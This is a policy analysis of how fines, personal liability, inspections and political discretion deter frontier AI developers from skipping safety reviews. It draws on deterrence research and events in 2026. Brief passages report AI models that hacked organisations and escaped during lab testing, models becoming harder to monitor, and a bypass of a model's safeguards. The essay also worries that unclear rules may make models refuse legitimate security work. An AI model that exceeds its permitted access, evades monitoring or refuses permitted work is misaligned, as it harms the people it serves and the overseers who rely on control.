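Repeating the 90-day, $70 million training run from the earlier example would be cheap for a developer of this size, but the delay would cost it almost $1 billion in lost business. Deletion is most useful against internal deployment, where there may be no sales to suspend. But it has to happen before the developer can copy the model's weights, train a smaller model on its answers, or use its research ideas, because deleting the original would undo none of this.

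### Punishing individuals

The EU's fines and the state penalties apply to the "provider" and the developer respectively, so the people who decide to cheat may lose much less than the company does. Suppose a manager will receive a $2 million bonus if a model launches on time and expects to have changed jobs before any investigation ends. A $1.5 billion fine on the company gives that manager little reason to wait for the review.

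Prison, personal fines and bans from holding similar jobs would change the manager's calculation, even at a judgment-proof company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to sign a certification of their financial reports, and one who wilfully signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI certification statute could follow this model by requiring a named executive to sign the test results.

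Prosecutors would then have to prove what that person knew, which can be difficult in a company where hundreds of people handle a model. Juries may also be unwilling to blame an individual for a corporate failure, as the acquittal of Boeing's technical pilot suggests. A signature helps because an executive who has signed can't easily claim that somebody else was responsible for the tests, but it is weaker evidence that the executive knew the results were false.

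### The export controls of June 2026

The American government has already shown that it can quickly remove a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let users find security flaws in software and see how to exploit them.

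The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June. A regulator drafting a partial restriction would need to know whether the developer could apply it, because otherwise the restriction might shut down far more than the regulator intended.

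The reported reason for these controls was a weakness in the safeguards, not a skipped check or a false result, and there was no certification rule to violate. The controls are evidence of how fast a government can act when it has a suitable legal power and the company obeys, but not that it could find a hidden violation or make a developer give up a model that only its own staff used.

The interruption would also have been a fairly small financial penalty, so a quick suspension is valuable mainly because it stops the danger. By the earlier estimate, losing a new model for 18 days would cost the hypothetical developer about $197 million, less than half of what it gained by skipping a review.

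The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. It points to the administration's history of conflict with Anthropic. Since February, the Defense Department has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the two are fighting over this in court. The think tank wants any future power to restrict models to come with public disclosure and judicial review.

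Unpredictable punishment is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because developers have less reason to comply if they may be punished anyway. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by violating the rules, and violators face a 50 percent chance of a $1.5 billion sanction. If compliant developers are never sanctioned, the expected loss from violating is $750 million, so the developer complies. But if compliant developers also face a 20 percent chance of the sanction, because officials act on suspicion or dislike, complying reduces the expected loss by only 30 percent of $1.5 billion, or $450 million. That is less than the $500 million gain, so the developer would do better to violate the rules.

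### Whether governments would carry out the threat

A severe sanction deters only if the developer believes that the government would use it. Suppose that a ban on all of a developer's models would cost it $20 billion, but the developer sees only a 2 percent chance that the government would impose one after proving a violation. The ban adds $400 million to the expected cost of getting caught. A $1.5 billion fine that the government has an 80 percent chance of imposing adds $1.2 billion.

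The government's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government can more easily punish a developer it depends on when another can replace it. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic. Punishing a supplier would be harder if several had broken the same rule, or if no rival had a comparable model, which could be the case if one developer won a decisive race.

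A regulator can make its threats more believable by keeping them narrow. Blocking a developer's newest model does far less damage than a complete ban because customers can still use the older ones. A regulator could also start by stopping new sales, give hospitals and public services time to find a replacement, and appoint an outside supervisor if the developer still refused to comply. Without intermediate steps like these, a regulator has to choose between a small fine and a total shutdown, and it will usually choose the fine.

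The EU also risks retaliation from the US government, because the leading developers are American. Webull, citing CNBC, reports that President Trump threatened a "substantial" tariff after European regulators fined Google €1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. The threat did not stop the EU from enforcing its other technology laws. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies within a week. Removing a leading AI model from the market would be a bigger step than a fine, because European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors could still use.

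### What courts would allow

The AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and these aims can conflict. The earlier formula divided the harm by the chance of punishment. It gave a fine of $20 billion for the hypothetical developer, because the one violator in ten who is punished must also pay for the nine who escape. But a court would be judging only that one violator, and Article 101 does not list the chance of detection among the factors the Commission must weigh. The Commission could argue that a smaller fine would not be dissuasive, though it would still have to keep the fine within 3 percent of turnover.

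Developers also have procedural rights. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. Rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 give developers access to the case file, protect confidential information and set time limits, according to Sorainen (2026). A developer that appeals may gain time, but the EU's Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as cancel or reduce it.

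The US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep the entire $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country, because the loss would have been grossly disproportionate to the offence. A developer facing a multibillion-dollar fine for a violation that hurt nobody would probably make the same argument. Congress could strengthen the regulator's position by stating in the statute how dangerous an unreviewed release is and how judges should calculate the fine.

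The delay in imposing a penalty may be a bigger problem than its size. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. An AI regulator seeking to fine a developer for falsifying tests might also have to go to trial, which could take years. It would therefore need a separate power to suspend the model during the case.

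### What the EU has done since August 2026

The EU is the first place to test penalties of this size on frontier developers. Enforcement began on 2 August through the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, another for companies that build products on general-purpose models, and a tool for complaints about AI systems. A panel of 60 independent experts assists the office.

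By then, the Commission had both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked three organisations during tests to look into. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such a request is a preliminary step and does not imply that a company has broken the law.

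In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company, fined either, or withdrawn a model.

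That pace reflects the European Commission's stated approach, which is to use technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keep its formal powers for when they are not enough. Discussion may work well with a developer that has made an honest mistake, but one that is concealing a violation can keep profiting from it while the discussions continue.

Several civil-society groups want the Commission to be tougher. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to support every available step, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about compute and test results.

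The AI Act exempts research, and in both incidents the companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such cases. According to Stanciuc, the Commission might still treat the incidents as failures to assess risks properly during internal research. If the courts reject that argument, a developer could use an unapproved model for research without risking a fine under the Act, however large the maximum.

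## What other industries show about detection and severity

In Becker's basic condition, doubling the chance of punishment deters a violation as much as doubling the penalty. But criminologists have found that offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the penalty. Most of their evidence is about street crime, though economists have also studied how taxpayers, employers and factories react to inspections and fines.

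### Street crime

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews this research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) gives American policymakers similar advice, but it summarises Nagin's work, so it isn't separate evidence.

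Three of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin considers convincing found no deterrent effect from harsher treatment. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, made no apparent difference. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less once they turned 18 and faced adult courts. A national survey found the same, although the young men in it knew that their risk of jail had risen. But California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two convictions for serious felonies, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with only one.

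The evidence on policing is more consistent. In one randomized experiment, police doubled their patrols at the places with the most crime, and calls reporting crimes fell by 6 to 13 percent. During terror alerts in Washington, police presence around the National Mall seems to have risen by about half, and crime there fell. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force, and robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. That is less encouraging for an AI regulator, because a falsified safety test is more like fraud than robbery.

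Nagin cautions that almost all the evidence concerns catching offenders, the first step before prosecution, conviction and sentencing. This research therefore supports catching more violators as a way for an AI regulator to deter violations. Winning more court cases would in theory raise p just as much, but criminologists have much less evidence that this deters anyone.

Severity may still matter. Most of the disappointing results come from making long sentences longer, and Nagin thinks that each added year deters less than the one before. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of a short jail term made many people pay. Fines for frontier developers are still low. Raising California's maximum from $1 million to $1 billion would be very different from adding five years to a 20-year sentence, because it would turn a trivial cost into one larger than the hypothetical developer's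 gain.

Companies also differ from the people in these studies. Many criminals act on impulse or don't know what sentence they face, whereas a developer's lawyers can look up the maximum fine, so companies should be more sensitive to severity. Nagin suggests that certainty matters so much partly because people can lose friends and a job after an arrest, whatever the sentence. A developer may also lose customers, but the managers responsible may have left by then.

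There is less research on companies themselves. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, found the most consistent effects where regulators combined several measures. Single measures, including punishment alone, had weaker or less consistent effects.

### Tax returns

Tax evasion resembles falsifying a safety test because both involve giving the authorities false information. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others gave a 50 percent chance.

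The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else had already reported, such as wages reported by an employer or interest reported by a bank, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income, and the effect was larger when an audit was certain than when it was only possible. Neither changed how much people declared of the income others had reported, because there was almost no evasion to deter.

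Denmark gets near-full tax compliance on wages without auditing most people or threatening them with enormous fines. The tax office can use computers to compare the salary a worker reports with the salary the employer reports, so a worker who understates it is almost certain to be caught.

An AI regulator could check declared compute in the same way, against the records of cloud providers and utilities. But nobody outside an AI company routinely keeps a record of its test results or of the models its engineers use. A certification law could create such records by having outside evaluators send their scores directly to the regulator, and by requiring tamper-resistant monitors that log which model each group of servers is running.

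A third party's records are only useful if the third party has no reason to lie. A Danish employer gains little by understating wages, because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also own stakes in the company, so a regulator would have to check their records more carefully than a tax office checks an employer's wage reports.

### Workplace inspections

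Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

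In his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years. He also said that injury logs can be a misleading measure of enforcement. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can then show more injuries even if the workplace has become safer. The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead. An AI regulator could be misled in the same way if it judged its success by the number of incidents that developers reported.

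The study is slightly weaker than the word "randomized" suggests, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample and had to build their own comparison group. The Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

The same three researchers later ran a larger study with a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen for a federal inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. Among the workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance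 (p = 0.07). If it is right, inspections are still good value, because at $3,400 each they prevented a serious injury for about $4,250.

Both studies compare workplaces that inspectors visited with workplaces they did not, so they measure the effect of a visit rather than deterrence in Becker's sense. If the fear of a visit made every dangerous workplace safer, the unvisited workplaces would improve too, and the comparison would not detect the effect. The studies are better evidence that inspectors help companies find and fix problems. Such help would be useful against accidental violations, but less so against a developer that already knows what it is hiding.

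### Pollution inspections

Another experiment in Gujarat, where the auditor trial took place, tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each chosen plant was due for one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. This more than doubled the inspection rate.

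Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, which they attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' model, an inspection assigned by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator has poor information about who is polluting.

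This result is compatible with the criminologists' finding, because Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from another visit. If only one visit in a hundred leads to a serious penalty, doubling visits from one and a half a year to three raises the yearly chance of such a penalty from 1.5 to 3 percent.

Punishing one company can greatly improve compliance at others that hear about it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations by about two thirds in the following year across the state where it was imposed. Nearly all of this effect came from the regulator's stronger reputation, since mills that had not been fined also became more careful. Non-monetary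 sanctions had no detectable effect.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases penalties partly on a plant's record. It labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", then inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix every outstanding problem. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this approach.

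They describe a Texas oil refinery that caused a leak in 2011 when a valve was wrongly closed, and became a high priority violator. The next year, it was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar ones before. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and in 2013 it returned to normal treatment.

Blundell and colleagues analyzed more than 2.3 million quarterly observations, covering nearly all American plants in the most polluting industries over seven years. They used the plants' investment decisions to estimate how burdensome the plants found fines, inspections and the label itself. They then simulated a system that ignored each plant's record. In the simulation, pollution damage was 164 percent higher with the same total fines, and fines had to rise by 519 percent to keep damage at its present level.

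These figures come from a model in which plants plan ahead, and no regulator has tried the alternative. But the mechanism is plausible. Under escalation, a plant that commits a small violation risks a small fine now and several years of costly scrutiny afterwards. Escalation suits a regulator like the EPA, because bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps limit the fines it can impose.

### Harrington's puzzle

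Under Becker's condition, plants would be expected to break pollution rules when the expected penalty is lower than the cost of compliance. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, pointed out that this condition seemed to fail for American pollution rules. Regulators rarely inspected most plants and seldom imposed fines even when they discovered a violation, yet experts believed that most plants complied most of the time.

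Harrington's own explanation was escalation. Suppose compliance costs a plant $10 million a year, and the regulator divides plants into two groups.

| | Normal group | Watch group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each year | 20% | 50% |
| Consequence of a discovered violation | No fine, but the plant joins the watch group | $16 million fine |
| Consequence of a clean inspection | None | One-in-five chance of returning to the normal group |

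A plant in the watch group expects to pay $8 million a year in fines if it violates, which is less than the cost of complying. But complying also gives it a 10 percent chance each year of returning to the normal group, where it can pollute without a fine until the next inspection catches it. If the plant values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, returning to the normal group is worth $27 million. A 10 percent chance of that a year from now is worth about $2.4 million today, which is enough to make complying the better choice.

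Plants in this example spend two thirds of their time in the watch group and therefore comply two thirds of the time. The regulator inspects 40 percent of plants in an average year. If it spread those inspections evenly and charged everyone the same $16 million fine, the expected fine would be $6.4 million and no plant would comply.

This explains why a plant on the watch list would comply, but under the same explanation, plants in the normal group always violate. To explain why most plants comply most of the time, researchers have looked for consequences of a violation other than the fine, and some have questioned whether the puzzle exists.

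Publicity can also improve compliance. Amendments passed in 1996 required American water suppliers to tell their customers each year about any violation of drinking-water standards. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead used national data from 1990 to 2001 to compare suppliers before and after the change, and found that disclosure reduced violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found a much larger effect for workplace safety. A single press release about one employer's violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have.

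Compliance may also be cheaper than it looks. A plant that has already bought a filter saves little by switching it off. Managers may also overestimate the risk of an inspection, want a good relationship with the officials who issue their permits, or think they should obey the law.

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubt that there is much of a paradox. In Norwegian data, they found that minor violations were common and brought little punishment, while serious violations were rare and carried a credible threat of harsh sanctions. This is roughly what Becker would have predicted. Low average fines can also be misleading, because the heaviest penalties may deter so well that regulators hardly ever impose them.

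An AI regulator should therefore not expect small fines to work just because they seem to have worked on factories. Much of a factory's compliance is visible equipment that stays in place once paid for, whereas a developer has to decide with each new model whether to submit it for review.

### Smuggled AI chips

American export controls provide the closest existing evidence on AI, because they cover the same hardware and evading them involves large profits and deliberate concealment. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

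If these chips were all H100s and one owner had them all, 140,000 would be enough for almost nine of the 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, while the low estimate would not be enough for one. Officials who can't estimate the number of violations to within a factor of ten will also struggle to tell whether their penalties are working.

The law allows severe penalties for violating export controls. A criminal violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, can also impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. That fine alone should deter a seller that makes a 50 percent profit on its illegal sales if the chance of punishment is above 25 percent.

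Chinese prices suggest that the real chance was lower. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, and that buyers paid about 50 percent more than the American price. Competition between smugglers should push this premium down towards the cost of smuggling, including the risk of punishment. If smugglers risked losing twice the value of the chips, a 50 percent premium would cover at most a 25 percent chance of punishment, and less once they had paid for transport and middlemen. This estimate is rough because many of the people involved live where American prosecutors can't reach them.

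The bureau has had few people to find them. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, through which many of the chips passed. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, which is still less than half of what the hypothetical developer would gain by skipping one review.

Prosecutors have nevertheless brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

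At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the middle estimate of smuggling for all of 2024 is $3.5 billion. If the allegations are true, one group moved about a seventh of that amount in a few weeks. In that case, smuggling in 2025 was probably much larger than the 2024 estimate, or the estimate was too low.

The alleged method also shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still there. More visits of the same kind would not have exposed the substitution. It would have been harder to hide if inspectors had switched on a random sample of machines, or if the chips had reported their own location.

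Unlike the smugglers, large manufacturers have found legal ways around the rules. When the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 chip in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800, a version with slower connections that fell just outside the restrictions, and sold it to China. It did the same with later chips as the rules tightened. AI developers may respond to certification similarly, by training models just below a compute threshold or arranging internal use so that it doesn't count as deployment. More inspectors or higher fines would not stop this, because it would not violate the rules.

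Some large companies break export rules, and punishment can take years. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chip maker SMIC that ended in 2022. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the equipment, but less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

### A handful of very rich developers

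Most of these studies measure averages over hundreds or thousands of workplaces. A 9 percent reduction in injuries is valuable when there are many injuries to prevent. But if six developers each submitted four models a year and broke the rules on 20 percent of them, a 9 percent reduction would lower expected violations only from 4.8 a year to 4.4. If any one violation could cause a catastrophe, the public would be only slightly safer. The Danish result on wages is more relevant because outside records prevented almost all cheating.

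The small number of developers also makes it hard to learn from experience. A regulator would need about 430 decisions before a policy change and another 430 after it to detect reliably that the change had cut the violation rate from 10 percent to 5 percent. At 24 decisions a year, that would take about 18 years before the change and 18 after it, even if the regulator discovered every violation. The regulator will therefore have to choose its policy mainly from theory and from evidence in other industries.

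Having few developers solves Gujarat's main problem, because a regulator with six companies doesn't have to choose which to inspect. It could in effect put all of them on a watch list like the EPA's from the start. That would be safer than waiting for a first offence, because escalation means treating the first offence lightly, which is too risky when it involves an unreviewed frontier model.

The certainty principle probably applies in part to AI developers. Their managers are more likely than a burglar to know and consider the maximum fine, so severity should matter more to them. But none of these studies covered a company deciding whether to break a rule for a gain of $500 million, let alone for a better chance of winning a $1 trillion race. The chip cases involve the closest sums, and in those cases penalties of up to 20 years in prison did not stop smuggling when one officer covered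 a whole region.

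## How tougher enforcement can backfire

Tougher enforcement does not always make developers comply. They can instead leave the regime, hide their violations better, or stop telling the regulator about their mistakes. Honest developers may do the same if they fear punishment for violations they did not commit.

### Voluntary schemes

A developer joins a voluntary certification scheme only if the benefits outweigh the burdens, which limits how strict the scheme can be. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft and misuse in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They expect an industry-run certification programme to offer weak incentives to join, and therefore to set lenient requirements. The government could instead certify only its own suppliers, with federal contracts as the reward, but very strict requirements might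 still keep developers away.

Developers readily sign commitments that require little of them. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord's controls are voluntary, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) indicates.

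*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger incentive. A government commission would license several private certifiers, and a developer could choose to join one, meet its safety standards and undergo annual audits. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from victims' lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The certifier could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the rules. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model.

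The earlier figures give a rough idea of how long a review developers would accept under such a scheme. By skipping a review, the hypothetical developer took on $200 million of expected liability for an accident. If that accident would result from customers' misuse, and the developer faced no other liability for misuse, the safe harbour would be worth $200 million per model. Waiting costs the developer about $11 million a day, so it would accept a review of up to 18 days. If the certifier insisted on 45 days, the developer would forgo the safe harbour and release its models unreviewed.

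A developer that could pay only $5 billion in damages would value the protection at $50 million, and would accept less than five days. The scheme would therefore appeal least to the developers least able to compensate victims. A legislature could also make the safe harbour too weak to attract members. Under one version that Ball considers, courts would only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise. Ball expects some developers to stay out in that case.

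Ball also wants to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If a certifier ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that had followed the rules. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But there are only about six frontier developers, so the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so might expose half the industry to lawsuits.

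### Leaving a mandatory regime

Moving abroad lets a developer avoid a law only if the law depends on where the developer trains its models or has its offices. The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market, wherever the company is based. To escape a law like that, a developer has to give up the market as well.

A developer can withhold a single product from a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the hypothetical developer's sales, keeping a new model out for a year would cost it about $800 million. The developer would hold the model back if it thought it had more than a 53 percent chance of a $1.5 billion fine even when it complied.

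Foreign developers may already be out of reach. The Center for American Progress lists DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies developing frontier models. An American regulator could block their sales, but it could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. It could still forbid domestic cloud companies from running uncertified models for their customers.

Strict domestic rules could increase total danger if enough users switched to uncertified models. Suppose certification halves the danger from domestic models, but a third of users move to foreign models that are three times as dangerous as domestic models were before certification. Total danger then rises by a third. This is a reason to cover foreign models too. It is a reason to weaken domestic rules only if covering foreign models proves impossible.

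### Punishing developers that complied

The earlier example of officials who act on suspicion or dislike illustrates a general rule. What deters a developer is the extra risk of punishment that it takes on by violating. It violates if its gain, G, is greater than

(chance of punishment if it violates − chance of punishment if it complies) × F

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit Png (1986) with emphasising that mistakes in both directions weaken deterrence. Letting a guilty developer go lowers the expected penalty for violating the rules, and punishing an innocent one raises the expected penalty for complying.

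A regulator that accepts weaker evidence can punish a larger share of violators and still deter fewer developers, because it may also punish more of those that comply. Suppose the penalty is $2 billion, and the regulator punishes 30 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant developers. Violating raises the risk of punishment by 28 percentage points, for an expected cost of $560 million, so a developer that would gain $500 million by violating complies. The regulator then starts accepting weaker evidence, and punishes 45 percent of violators but also 25 percent of compliant developers. Violating now raises the risk by only 20 points, for an expected cost of $400 million, so the same developer violates.

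A penalty above $2.5 billion would restore deterrence. But the regulator's mistakes would then cost a compliant developer an average of at least $625 million per review, as much as the new model earns in 57 days. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities, and an expected loss this large would give the developer a good reason to leave the field.

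Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the theory in two laboratory experiments. Participants could steal from each other, and the experimenters sometimes punished the wrong people or let thieves go. Both kinds of error increased theft. Wrongful punishment increased it more, but the difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca held the expected benefit of stealing constant.

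Some wrongful punishments do not weaken deterrence. If a court convicts the wrong person of a robbery, that person faced the same risk of wrongful conviction whether or not he had committed a different robbery. Rizzolli and Stanca distinguish such mistakes of identity from mistakes of act, in which a court punishes an offence that never happened. Mistakes of act do weaken deterrence, and most of an AI regulator's mistakes will be of this kind, because it will usually know who made a model but may misjudge whether the developer broke a rule.

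Noisy tests are one source of such mistakes. Suppose a regulator fines any developer whose model fails the earlier test of dangerous requests, and the limit is dangerous help in 1 percent of attempts. The violator's model gives such help in 1.5 percent of attempts, and the compliant developer's in 0.8 percent. The table shows the smallest penalty that would cancel a $500 million gain, and what that penalty would cost a compliant developer on average.

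| Evidence required for a fine | Violators fined | Compliant developers fined | Penalty needed | Average cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing one test of 500 prompts | 76% | 21% | $920 million | $196 million |
| Failing two such tests in a row | 58% | 5% | $940 million | $43 million |
| Failing one test of 5,000 prompts | Over 99% | 5% | $530 million | $27 million |

Requiring a second failure removes more than three quarters of the cost to compliant developers and hardly changes the penalty needed, although the regulator fines fewer violators. A larger test works even better, and a few thousand extra prompts cost almost nothing compared with these sums.

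### Unclear rules and political discretion

Unclear standards cause similar mistakes, because a developer can't be sure it is complying. It may then take excessive precautions, such as making its model refuse legitimate security work, or decide that trying to comply is pointless. Nolan (2026) reported on this problem in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, two months after the White House ordered its "voluntary framework". Smaller developers probably suffer most, since they have fewer government contacts who could tell them what officials want.

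Political discretion is more damaging than honest error. Suppose developers that the government likes face a 10 percent risk of a sanction and developers that it dislikes face a 60 percent risk, whether or not they comply. Complying then reduces nobody's risk, so no penalty, however large, will deter evasion. A higher penalty only makes the government's favour more valuable. If the penalty is $2 billion, moving into the favoured group is worth $1 billion, and a developer might lobby for that instead of doing safety work.

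The Center for American Progress fears that a president could abuse the American approval practice by holding back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It suggests that the government could also give one political party early access as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other. The think tank does not show that either of these hypothetical abuses has happened, but it argues that outsiders would be unable to tell because the rules and decisions are secret.

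There is still a serious case for the practice. In May, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI because officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before they went on sale. Congress had passed no certification law, and a regulator that first had to write detailed rules could not have stopped a model as fast as the Commerce Department did in June. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions unanswered.

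The need to act quickly justifies giving officials an emergency power to stop a model, but it doesn't justify keeping the approval standard secret. Officials may have to hide their test questions so that developers can't prepare for them, but they can still publish what a model must achieve and explain each refusal. If courts or Congress could also overturn restrictions, as the Center for American Progress proposes, developers would have more reason to believe that complying would keep them out of trouble.

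### Hiding mistakes

Malik showed that heavier penalties make concealment more worthwhile. This applies to honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations. Suppose a developer forgets to run a required test, and the law imposes the same $2 billion penalty for a missing result as for a fake one. Faking the result then adds nothing to the penalty, and it may lower the chance that anyone notices the test was skipped. Polinsky and Shavell propose making penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that an offender always has a reason not to commit a worse one.

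Fear of punishment can also make a company avoid learning about its own problems. If a bad test result is likely to become evidence in court, managers may run fewer tests and ask engineers to write less down. The regulator would then lose the records its audits depend on.

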